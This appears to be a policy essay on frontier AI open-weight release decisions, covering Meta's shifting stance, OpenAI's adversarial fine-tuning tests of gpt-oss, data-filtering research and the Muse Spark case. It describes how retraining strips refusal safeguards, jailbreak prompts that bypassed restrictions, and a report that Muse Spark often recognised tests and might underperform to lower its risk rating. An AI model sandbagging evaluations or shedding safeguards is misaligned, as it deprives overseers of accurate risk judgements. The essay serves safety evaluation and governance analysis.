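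The second essay, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, appeared on 30 July 2025. Zuckerberg still wanted to share the benefits of AI as widely as possible, but he now treated safety as a reason to hold some models back. He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took the passage as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less.

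On Meta's investor call the same day (Meta, 2025), an analyst asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking on open source had changed now that Meta was seeking larger returns on its infrastructure. Zuckerberg said that it hadn't particularly, and that Meta had never published everything. He then gave a reason for withholding models that the essay had not mentioned. Some models were becoming too large for most people to run, so publishing them might be "primarily helping competitors". He mentioned safety as a separate concern. Someone who had read only the essay would have assumed that any later decision to withhold a model was made out of caution.

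The third essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), again gave safety as a reason for openness, but with a much broader argument. Zuckerberg now based safety on a balance of power, in which many people and businesses have capable AI and keep one another in check. In his view, the most dangerous scenario would be leading laboratories "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". He also wrote that any policy that slowed American releases, "even by a month", could add significant risk to American leadership.

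Meta's accompanying commitment was more modest than this argument might suggest. The essay treats concentrated power as the main danger, but Meta promised only to "resume releasing some open source models soon" while it focused on delivering personal agents to billions of people.

PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, noticed that the essay never mentions advertising, the source of nearly all Meta's income. This omission makes Zuckerberg's essays a poor guide to B, though it doesn't show that he was insincere. His answers to investors, who press him on returns, are a better guide.

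### When openness becomes a creed

Withholding a model hurts a company that has praised openness for years, even if the company has an excellent reason. In Fearon's terms, Meta has tied its hands with two public promises, to be open and to withhold dangerous models. The promise to be open is much better known, and breaking it disappoints developers, gives journalists an easy story and may drive away staff who joined because of it.

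These costs belong in B, because the company avoids them by releasing the weights. If withholding would cost the developer in the invented example $100 million in lost goodwill, B rises from $500 million to $600 million. L then has to exceed about $1.83 billion instead of $1.5 billion. A company can reduce the cost by presenting the closure as temporary, as Meta did with the first Muse Spark, according to The Next Web (2026). That makes withholding a model today easier, but it also leads people to expect the company to publish one later.

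Beliefs can influence a company's decision apart from any effect on profit, especially when its founder controls it, as Zuckerberg acknowledges he controls Meta. He has said that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. The directors may worry more about lawsuits and scandals than he does, but they serve a company that profits from releasing models, so profit will still influence their decision.

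Someone's beliefs about openness also affect how they read evidence of danger. Suppose testers find that a new model can discover serious flaws in widely used software. Someone who thinks the danger comes from access to the model will want to keep the weights private, while someone who thinks it comes from unequal access may want to publish them so that everyone who maintains software can find the flaws too. A worse test result can then make the second person more eager to release the model, which makes it hard to say what result would persuade them to withhold it.

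Zuckerberg is more tentative about biology and chemistry. He writes that there are few precedents for judging the risk, and that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a scale that mattered. He proposes adjusting the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". That could work for a hosted model, but with open weights the first harmful example would come too late. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Meta's framework, under which a test result should stop a release before anyone is hurt.

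The strongest argument for his underlying belief still deserves consideration. It is that most people who get a powerful model will use it for ordinary purposes, and many will use it for defence. Governments and companies have far more computing power than criminals, so they get more out of the same model. Outsiders found and fixed flaws in open-source software for decades before AI, and companies used open models to patch their systems after security incidents in the summer of 2026. Another part of the argument is that a small group that alone controls the most capable AI could gain power over everyone else, which might be as hard to reverse as a release of weights. And if only some developers hold back, they may leave the field to people with worse intentions.

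The best reply is that a balance of power protects people only if the defenders can respond in time. A software company may be able to patch a flaw within days, although many of its customers will install the patch late. A vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and manufacture, so even a million well-intentioned people with a good model could not undo the harm done by one person who used it to start an epidemic. Zuckerberg compares the situation to a court case in which both sides have a superintelligent lawyer, but a court also has a judge and gives both sides time to prepare. The historical record is also weak evidence here, because few people had the skill to make a biological weapon, and a model might supply that skill.

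Parts of the 2026 essay support the reply. Zuckerberg wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster, but neither measure will protect anyone until governments carry it out. He also wants laboratories to give the US government early versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems, and he accepts that where American laboratories are several months ahead, taking more time to reduce new risks "may lead to safer solutions". He thereby concedes that defenders sometimes need a head start, which a developer can't give them once it has published the weights.

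A laboratory that withholds the weights can still offer hosted access to billions of people, as Meta plans to do with its agents. Hosted access doesn't distribute power as fully as publishing the weights, because the host could cut off users, raise prices or favour its own products. Competition between several hosts would reduce that problem but not remove it. The case for openness is therefore quite strong where defenders can act quickly, but weak for biological weapons, which are among the risks a withholding threshold is meant to cover.

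Platformer, a technology newsletter, called Zuckerberg's essay "facile" and "self-serving" and pointed to scientists who had used AI to engineer new viruses, though these were harmless to humans. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute responded to Zuckerberg by telling Fortune (2026) that governments should arrange a pause in advanced AI development. Neither response really answers the argument about weights, because a self-serving argument may still be correct and a pause in development goes much further than keeping a model's weights private.

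### What a rival's release does to the threshold

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek caused something close to panic among American AI companies and their investors. Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business* quotes Zuckerberg as saying the news had "only strengthened our conviction" about openness. He said there would be a global open-source standard, and that it was important for the United States that the standard be American.

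A rival's release can make a company more eager to release its own model. It can also make withholding seem pointless, because one more model seems to add little risk once a comparable one is available. The company expects less blame if something goes wrong, and any harm will be harder to trace to its model.

A competitor's release can make withholding a model no longer worthwhile for a developer, even if the developer hasn't changed its mind about the danger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that A and B Labs have each promised to withhold models above the same level of risk. For each of them, the gain from being the first to release is $500 million, L is $1.6 billion, p is 0.3 and H is $50 million. The right-hand side of the inequality comes to $530 million, so both withhold. Then a third company that has made no promise publishes a similar model. A's gain falls to $300 million because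 its model is no longer new, but L falls to $600 million and H to $10 million. Withholding now saves A only $190 million in expected losses, so A releases its model. With two such models available, B Labs has even less to fear from releasing its own.

The argument from marginal risk is sound when a comparable model is already public and will stay public, and when the new one adds little even after people have modified both. A developer should establish this by testing the two models on the same dangerous tasks, because similar scores on general benchmarks aren't enough.

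The cost of running a model also affects how much risk its release adds. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and needs two powerful desktop computers to run locally, according to Mint. Muse Glimmer, which Meta published in August 2026, has 30 billion and runs on a single graphics chip, according to Constellation Research. If a small model like this matched a large one at a dangerous task, its release would add a good deal of risk even though the ability was already public, because many more people could use that ability.

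The argument that a release adds little danger becomes circular when the developers' own releases create the danger that each assumes will exist anyway. Suppose two developers each publish a model because they expect the other to. Each can truthfully say that its model added little to what the other released, but if both had kept their promises to withhold, neither model would be available.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the danger would still exist if every developer that uses this argument had kept to its threshold. If a company without a threshold has already published an equally dangerous model, the answer is yes, and one more release may do little further harm. If the answer is no, the developers are using one another's breaches as an excuse. A forecast that someone will soon publish such a model is an even weaker justification. Releasing the weights may be justified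 once that happens, but until then, each month of delay gives defenders time to prepare.

National rivalry makes circular reasoning more tempting. Zuckerberg argues that restrictions are especially unwise if other countries choose less restrictive paths, and that even a month's delay may cost America its lead. He may be right about the competition, but a Chinese developer can make the same argument about Meta. A developer that abandons its threshold whenever a foreign rival might release first will do so most readily for its most capable models.

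### Commercial reasons to keep a model closed

Some incentives favour withholding. Training costs have risen sharply since Zuckerberg explained the case for Llama in 2024. In July 2025, Meta expected to spend between $66 billion and $72 billion that year on data centres, servers and other capital equipment. A year later, its forecast for 2026 was $130 billion to $145 billion, and its second-quarter free cash flow was only $784 million. Investors funding this spending want to know how the models will make money.

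By July 2026, Meta had begun charging developers for access to Muse Spark through an API, which lets their software send requests to the hosted model. It had also launched paid subscriptions and was considering renting out its computers. Zuckerberg told investors that he expected a significantly higher margin on "selling intelligence" than on selling computing power directly. In 2024 he could say that giving the model away didn't harm the business, but now that Meta sells access, a customer who downloads the weights may no longer need to pay Meta.

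Exclusivity also helps products that Meta doesn't charge for per request. If Muse Spark makes Meta's glasses or assistant better than anyone else's, publishing the weights lets competitors build the same features. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". One way to keep that lead is to publish an older or slightly weaker model and keep the newest one closed. According to TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı*, Meta released the open version of Muse Spark only days after announcing its newest closed model.

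Liability could also make withholding in a developer's interest. If courts made developers pay for damage done with published weights, H would rise, and a developer might withhold a model even if nobody could prove that it had broken a promise. But a company can't pay more in damages than it has. A small developer that would go bankrupt after a $1 billion catastrophe has little extra reason to avoid a $100 billion one.

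Customers in security and defence may also pay for a model because their adversaries can't download it. Zuckerberg suggests that the US government might have "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. But other customers prefer open weights because they want to keep control of their data, and Constellation Research gives this demand as one reason Meta returned to open models.

When these pressures are strong enough, B becomes negative and the company closes the model even if its safety framework doesn't require it to. An observer who sees only that the weights are private can't tell whether the company is protecting the public or its revenue, because it would close the model in either case. The two reasons can easily occur together, as in July 2025, when Zuckerberg gave investors a commercial reason and a safety reason in the same answer.

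The difference shows when the commercial reason for withholding disappears. Suppose, using invented figures, that hosting a model is worth $600 million to a developer and publishing it is worth $300 million. The developer keeps it closed. A year later it has a better model to sell, so hosting the old one is worth only $100 million, while publishing it is still worth $300 million. B has gone from minus $300 million to plus $200 million, but the old model is still just as capable of helping someone build a weapon. A developer that closed it for commercial reasons will now want to release it. If the developer keeps it private, publishes a high risk rating and accepts the loss, outsiders have much better evidence that the threshold influenced its decision.

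## Checking whether safeguards survive the release of weights

A developer that wants to publish a model it has rated high-risk has a strong incentive to conclude that its safeguards work. Under the 2026 version of Meta's framework, that conclusion is enough to permit release. The instruction "deploy with mitigations" therefore restrains Meta only if the company doesn't count safeguards that users can remove. A reviewer can check this by asking whether each of a developer's safeguards would still work after someone downloads the weights.

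### What remains after the download

Filters, usage limits, identity checks and monitoring stay on the developer's servers when the weights are released. Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable any filter published alongside the weights. For models with dangerous hacking skills, Meta plans a second test with whichever of these protections are "available for the given deployment scenario". Meta controls none of them in an open release, so the second test should give the same result as the first.

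Researchers test how long the safeguards inside the weights last by retraining the model. In each step of retraining, a program processes a small batch of examples and then adjusts the weights slightly.

| Safeguard | What happens after download | Credit it deserves in an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring, usage limits, account bans | Users run the model without them | None |
| Refusal training | It stays in the file until someone retrains the model | Almost none against a determined attacker |
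| Later training meant to suppress dangerous knowledge | Several hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, usually undo it | Little |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | It can withstand thousands of steps, but users can supply the missing information | Some, if tests on the retrained model support it |

Developers of open-weight models have often relied on refusals as evidence of safety. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google and Meta estimated the possible harm from Gemma and Llama 3 by how often the released models refused unsafe requests. Wallace's team at OpenAI showed that refusal rates can reveal little about that harm by retraining gpt-oss-120b to comply with such requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities held up.

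On a set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining that removed its refusals and also covered biology and web browsing, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. Most of its gains in biology came from no longer refusing and from using a browser. The released version's score was therefore almost no guide to what the model could do if someone else retrained it.

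### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge largely intact, so a little more training can make it accessible again. The alternative is to keep the model from ever learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public test of this idea, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from the unfiltered text. For the most heavily filtered model, a program removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.

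Another version used a small classifier late in training to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the training compute, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology that is related to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

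O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the same subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best existing methods, which developers apply after the main training. When the researchers retrained models on harmless encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking, one of those existing methods, soon failed, but the filtered models regained no dangerous knowledge. Many users retrain open models for innocent purposes, so a safeguard that fails under harmless retraining will often be removed by accident.

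These models were much weaker than the best open-weight models of their size, and a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to success in a laboratory. Retraining for 10,000 steps also doesn't take much effort. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing power, since the harmless questions and texts they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

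The more serious weakness is that filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to use supplied text. The filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without a model. That is fair for a single fact, but less convincing for a novice who needs help understanding twenty papers and how they fit together.

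A developer can filter its training data and gain very little, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove hazardous material, and it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without halving the biology data. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they did about equally well on biology. OpenAI's cut may have been too small, since half of a very large amount of biology text is still a lot. Wallace and colleagues also suggest a more reassuring possibility, that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

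Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of data filtering matter a great deal, and that developers often publish too few of them to allow a comparison. From the research so far, they judge that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. It may be hard to use against cyberattacks, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. A developer therefore deserves no credit for reporting that it filtered its data unless someone has tested the model after retraining.

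### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

On 11 July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the company was postponing an open-weight model planned for the following week. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and that nobody could pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August. Wallace and colleagues describe the tests but don't mention the delay, so it is unclear what the extra weeks changed.

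OpenAI carried out worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b in two areas, biology and cybersecurity. Its researchers played an attacker with expert staff, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but could not build one like it from scratch. They used the company's own training software, which is better than most attackers would have. They did not try to increase the model's ability to do AI research, the third area that OpenAI's safety framework tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous there.

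The question was whether the retrained model would reach "High", the level at which OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards. In biology, a model is at that level if it gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. The results in biology were mixed, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows:

- On questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print, every model tested beat the score that marks the top fifth of experts (63 per cent), but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent.
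- On finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures, every model fell short of the median expert, who scored 42 per cent.
- On a new test built from 52 unpublished procedures, every model fell short of 36.4 per cent, the score that marks the top fifth of experts.

Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The model had never refused the hacking exercises before retraining, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as mishandling tools or running out of time. On professional-level exercises, the retrained version scored three percentage points below o3, a hosted OpenAI model. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help.

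OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area. Much of the case rests on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High. The retrained gpt-oss-120b was generally no better than o3, so it should be below High too. The inference is reasonable, but it carries over any mistake in o3's rating and doesn't show how far below High the retrained model was. In July 2025, less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated another of its hosted products, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

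### What gpt-oss added to the models already available

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss-120b would make open-weight models as a whole more dangerous. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran its own tests and found the retrained model generally did better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model available for comparison. The gap was about three to five points on four of SecureBio's question sets.

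Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss-120b itself and found that they could compete with the retrained version in biology. It concluded that its release would not significantly advance what open models could do. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same weights would have looked more like an advance. In a fast-moving field, any delay can reduce a model's marginal risk without making the model safer.

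The comparison was cautious in that Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals, which probably understated what the rivals could do and overstated what gpt-oss added. They also warned that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. It gave them an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and its researchers answered questions for an hour. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as most urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the most urgent.

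Some of these changed the experiment itself. OpenAI made the retraining a harder test by adding data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill in which the model trailed experts furthest. It also built the test of this skill from unpublished procedures, because models may have seen the published ones in training, and replaced an outdated virology test. Other changes clarified what kind of attacker the paper assumed and which failures were only refusals.

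OpenAI turned down three of the urgent recommendations. The first was to give the model several attempts at every test and count the best one. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little gain from doing it in the rest. The second was to drop the test on published procedures from its criteria, because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying it gave a warning signal that no other test did. The third was to estimate what an attacker could achieve by using an open model only for the questions that a hosted one refuses. OpenAI replied that this comparison would show little, because most of its test questions are harmless stand-ins that hosted models rarely refused. But the reviewers had a point, because a real attacker would ask the questions that hosted models do refuse.

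The review improved the work and is more than most developers have described for an open release, but the reviewers advised on the method and had no say in the decision. METR published its own summary of its review in October 2025, about two months after the weights were released.

### What the test could not show

Such a test can only set a lower limit on what attackers might achieve. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why attackers might achieve more than they did. Their training data was fairly small, left gaps, and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools and did not try putting back the documents OpenAI had filtered out, although much harmful ability depends on knowledge. Most of their questions were harmless stand-ins for steps that slow attackers down, and some scores were uncertain by several points.

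An attacker's ability to retry adds to the uncertainty. Wallace and colleagues extend the trend in their results to estimate that gpt-oss-120b would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking exercise to solve three-quarters of the exercises. They think needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network, but a well-funded group searching copies of open-source code on its own machines could make that many.

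Tests before release also cannot cover training methods and tools developed later. Both have improved since August 2025, and the weights published then are still available.

The case is a good precedent for how to test, but a weaker one for whether a developer would withhold a model. OpenAI delayed the release by some weeks to carry out the tests, but the result permitted release, so the case doesn't show what it would have done with a rating of High. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the same two models trained to sort content according to a written policy. The latest entries on OpenAI's list of releases, from September to early November 2026, include no open-weight model. That could reflect caution, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its best models closed, because it sells access to them. Wallace and colleagues had expected that even small open models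 might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then probably need new methods.

### What 80 and 40 per cent would mean

For biological and chemical risks, Meta's 2026 framework gives an example of the evidence it would accept before releasing a model rated above moderate. On BioTIER, SecureBio's test of how models respond to dangerous biology requests, the model must refuse or give a harmless answer at least 80 per cent of the time. The threshold falls to 40 per cent when testers use a typical set of attacks, such as prompts designed to get round refusals. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them for more dangerous models.

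A hosted model that only just passes gives unsafe answers to 20 in 100 plain requests and 60 in 100 requests that use the attacks. If a dangerous project needs answers to ten separate questions, and each attempt has an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting all ten at the first attempt is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6 per cent. With three attempts at each question, the chance of getting any one answer rises to 94 per cent and the chance of getting all ten to about 52 per cent. With five attempts at each, the chance of getting all ten is about 90 per cent.

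A score of 40 per cent could therefore be adequate for a host that notices repeated attempts and quickly closes the account, but poor for one that doesn't. Real attempts aren't independent. The model may refuse the same questions every time, in which case retrying them wouldn't help the attacker, or different attacks may work on different questions, in which case trying several would help.

Once the model can be downloaded, nobody limits the number of attempts, so the 90 per cent figure is more relevant even if the attacker never retrains the model. The 80 per cent figure may also be too generous, because Meta allows refusals by the model, the surrounding system or both to count. If the model alone gives safe responses to 55 requests in 100 and a filter on Meta's servers stops another 25, the hosted product passes, but the downloaded model scores only 55 per cent.

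Retraining makes both figures largely irrelevant. If it works as well as it did on gpt-oss, refusals fall to nearly zero, and the only remaining protection is the model's lack of knowledge. Suppose the retrained model attempts all 100 requests and experts find only five of its answers correct and useful. The weights may then be safe to publish, but the refusals contributed little to that safety. If experts find 70 correct and useful, the refusals were the only barrier, and they can't bring the risk of an open release down to moderate.

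Meta's framework gives some support for this stricter reading, since it says Meta will consider attackers who can retrain open-weight models. But the BioTIER criterion refers only to "a typical adversarial attack portfolio", and the framework doesn't specify whether that includes retraining. If retraining is included, almost no model that depends on refusals could pass the 40 per cent test. Otherwise, a model could pass even if a modest amount of further training would let attackers get everything it refuses to provide.

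### Questions to put to a release report

Meta has promised that its preparedness reports will describe how testers tried to bring out a model's abilities, how much time and money they spent, and what access outside evaluators had. A reader can hold it to that, and can put the same questions to any developer that claims its safeguards justify publishing weights:

- **Which version did the developer test?** The results should cover the exact file it published, without any filter around it, and a retrained version of that file. Even careful developers can leave gaps here. Wallace and colleagues report that the retrained gpt-oss-120b beat o3 by a point on practical know-how, while the model card puts o3 first, and they explain that the card used the release version and they used a slightly earlier one.
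- **Who retrained it?** The developer's own staff know the model best and may have the best tools. They also know that a high score could block the release, so it helps if an outside team has tried as well.
- **With what effort?** The report should give the computing time, the kind and amount of data, and the number of methods the team tried. It should also state whether scores were still rising when the team stopped. OpenAI described its imagined attacker's budget but did not publish what its own retraining had cost.
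- **Against what baseline?** Human experts, novices without AI and other open models each answer a different question. If the comparison is with other models, the report should name them, give the date and state whether the testers retrained those models too.
- **Who saw the results, and when?** Reviewers who receive them before release can still change the decision. The report should state whether they saw the full results or a summary, what they objected to, and whether they were free to publish their own account.

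## Comparing conduct with the commitment in the case of Muse Spark

Muse Spark is a large language model that Meta launched in April 2026 and at first offered only through its own servers. Meta judged that without safeguards the model posed a high chemical and biological risk. Six months later Meta published the weights of a later version. Outsiders can therefore compare Meta's framework with both its decision to keep weights private and its decision to release them.

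| Date in 2026 | Event | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Date on Meta's revised framework | – |
| 8 April | Meta publishes the framework and launches Muse Spark | Private |
| 28 April | Date on the safety report: chemical and biological risk "high" before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after | Private |
| May | Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, gives his first interview about the model | Private |
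| 4 June | Wang says that risks are harder to reduce once a model's weights are public | Private |
| 9 July | Date on the report for version 1.1, which outside developers can use through an API; Meta can't rule out high cyber risk before safeguards | Private |
| 10 August | Meta releases Muse Glimmer, a small model, and promises the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 | Glimmer public |
| 2 September | Meta has launched version 1.3 and won't say whether it will publish the weights | Private |
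| 12 October | Meta announces Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Private |
| 15 October | Meta releases Muse Spark Open, based on version 1.2 | Public |

### Meta's move away from openness and back

The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes Muse Spark as Meta's first AI model without open weights, although Zuckerberg had told investors in 2025 that Meta never published everything. At launch, the model was available on Meta's website and in its app, and a few users got a private preview of the API. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote on launch day that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

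Four months later Meta announced that it would focus on open-weight models again. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August and promised to release the weights of version 1.2 in the next few weeks. Meta released them 66 days later. In the meantime it launched version 1.3, but *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company would not say whether it would publish that version's weights too.

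Meta has not gone back to publishing its best models. Three days before it released Muse Spark Open, it announced two more advanced models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept both closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports Wang as saying that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. The article contrasts this with Zuckerberg's suggestion on a recent podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

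### What Meta's testers found

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model's chemical and biological risk before safeguards as high, because Meta could not rule out that public access would materially contribute to one of its threat scenarios. This is the cautious way to treat inconclusive evidence.

Wang said in June that Muse Spark was not at the level of the leading models. In biology, however, its scores were close to theirs. On VCT, a test of practical virology, it scored 49.7, against 49.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 46.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions about laboratory procedures it scored 87.3, ahead of GPT-5.4 and slightly behind Gemini.

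Meta also tested Muse Spark against three open models, which it did not name, on what it calls high-risk bottlenecks. These tests cover abilities that could help someone use a chemical or biological weapon.

| Bottleneck tests | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
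| Carrying out the operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did slightly better than Muse Spark on biological threats, equally well on carrying out the operation, and worse on chemical threats. Meta could have used its own results in April to argue that publishing Muse Spark would add little marginal risk, at least in biology. It still rated the model's risk as high, which counts in its favour.

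But a high rating required little change to Meta's plans, because Muse Spark was a hosted model and Meta was planning to put safeguards around it anyway. The rating would have required a much bigger change if Meta had wanted to publish the weights.

Meta used three kinds of safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. The system refuses dangerous requests, Meta detects and deters people who keep making them, and Meta monitors users' behaviour over longer periods. If Meta released the weights, only the refusals trained into the model would go with them. Muse Spark scored 98 per cent for refusals on BioTIER, well above the 80 per cent that Meta's framework gives as an example. But Meta tested the deployed system with its other protections in place, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would behave if its weights were released.

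The same applies to a repair Meta made before the launch. An outside team found a handful of prompts that got round the model's restrictions, and Meta patched most of these weaknesses in its assistant.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognising tests more often than any other model it had examined. A model that recognises a test might deliberately perform worse and receive too low a risk rating. Meta's own follow-up found that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. Meta conceded that it could not rule out more sophisticated deception. That possibility matters less for chemical and biological risk, where the model already had a high rating, than for cyber risk and loss of control, where Meta rated the model moderate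 or lower without relying on safeguards.

### Whether the hosted launch followed the framework

On Meta's own evidence, the April launch met the main conditions of the revised framework. Meta rated the model before adding safeguards, then added and tested them, and judged the residual risk to be moderate or lower. It limited that judgement to deployment within its assistant, Meta AI.

Meta's launch-day announcement listed the safety report among the work it was presenting, but the report is dated 20 days later. Outsiders therefore had little chance to check Meta's reasoning before people started using the model. Because Meta hosted the model, it could still have corrected a mistake after release. The same delay would matter far more for published weights, which can't be recalled.

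Meta also revised its rules just before it launched Muse Spark, a model whose release the old rules might have restricted. The 2025 version banned releasing high-risk models externally, but it would probably have allowed Muse Spark in Meta's own app. The private API preview would have been harder to justify unless Meta argued that safeguards had already lowered the model's rating, an argument it no longer needed under the 2026 version.

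Companies often prepare new rules and new products together, and a framework that covered loss of control suited Muse Spark better than the old one, so the timing doesn't show that Meta changed the rule to get this model out. But Meta was able to change the consequences of a high rating a day before launching a model that received one, which makes the rule a weak constraint even if the company had good reasons for the change.

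### Why Meta kept the weights private

Wang gave the safety explanation himself at a conference in San Francisco on 4 June. He said that Meta has many ways to reduce risks when it launches a model in a product, and that "it's much harder to do that when you open-source the model". Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'* (2026) reports the remark and also says that Muse Spark had triggered internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks.

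His explanation fits the April test results well. Meta had found a high risk and relied on safeguards that mostly worked only on its own servers. If Meta applied its framework honestly, it had to keep the weights private until it had other safeguards or better evidence.

However, Zuckerberg had already said in July 2025, months before anyone could test the finished Muse Spark, that Meta would be careful about which models it released openly. The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI* concluded at the time that Meta didn't seem to be planning to release its most advanced AI. The test results may have confirmed a decision that Meta had largely made for other reasons.

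One such reason is product exclusivity. Observer notes that Meta deployed the model only in its own products and gave it shopping features tied to Instagram and Facebook content. *Life After Llama* likewise describes Meta as investing in the capabilities that matter most for its products.

Cost is another possible explanation, since Meta's heavy spending on data centres gave it an obvious interest in charging for access. But this explains why Meta would want to host Muse Spark better than why it had to close the model completely, because a company can sell hosted access and publish the weights as well, though it would earn less.

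The evidence on competition is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that it could match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing effort. Weights don't reveal how a company achieved such efficiency, but they let rivals benefit from it, a concern Zuckerberg had already raised with investors. But Meta was behind its rivals in April, and a company that is behind often gains from giving its model away, as Meta had with Llama.

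These explanations are compatible. Meta had a sound safety reason to keep the weights private, and enough commercial reasons to do so even without it. Wang may well have cared about the biological risk while his colleagues cared about revenue, without anyone having to choose between the two.

### How much an act of withholding proves

Bayes' rule shows how far an observer should change their mind after seeing a company withhold a model. Let S be the hypothesis that a developer is sincere, meaning that it would withhold a dangerous model even if releasing it paid better. Let C be the hypothesis that it is commercial and withholds only when that pays. W is the observation that it withheld the weights. Then

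P(S | W) = P(W | S) × P(S) / [P(W | S) × P(S) + P(W | C) × P(C)]

The figures that follow are illustrative, not estimates of Meta. Suppose the observer starts out undecided, with a probability of 50 per cent for each hypothesis. A sincere developer would withhold this model with a probability of 90 per cent. A commercial one would withhold it with a probability of 70 per cent, because hosting the model also happens to pay. The result is

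0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.80 = 56 per cent

If 45 of 50 sincere developers and 35 of 50 commercial ones withhold the model, a developer picked at random from the 80 that withheld it has about a 56% chance of being sincere, only slightly better than even.

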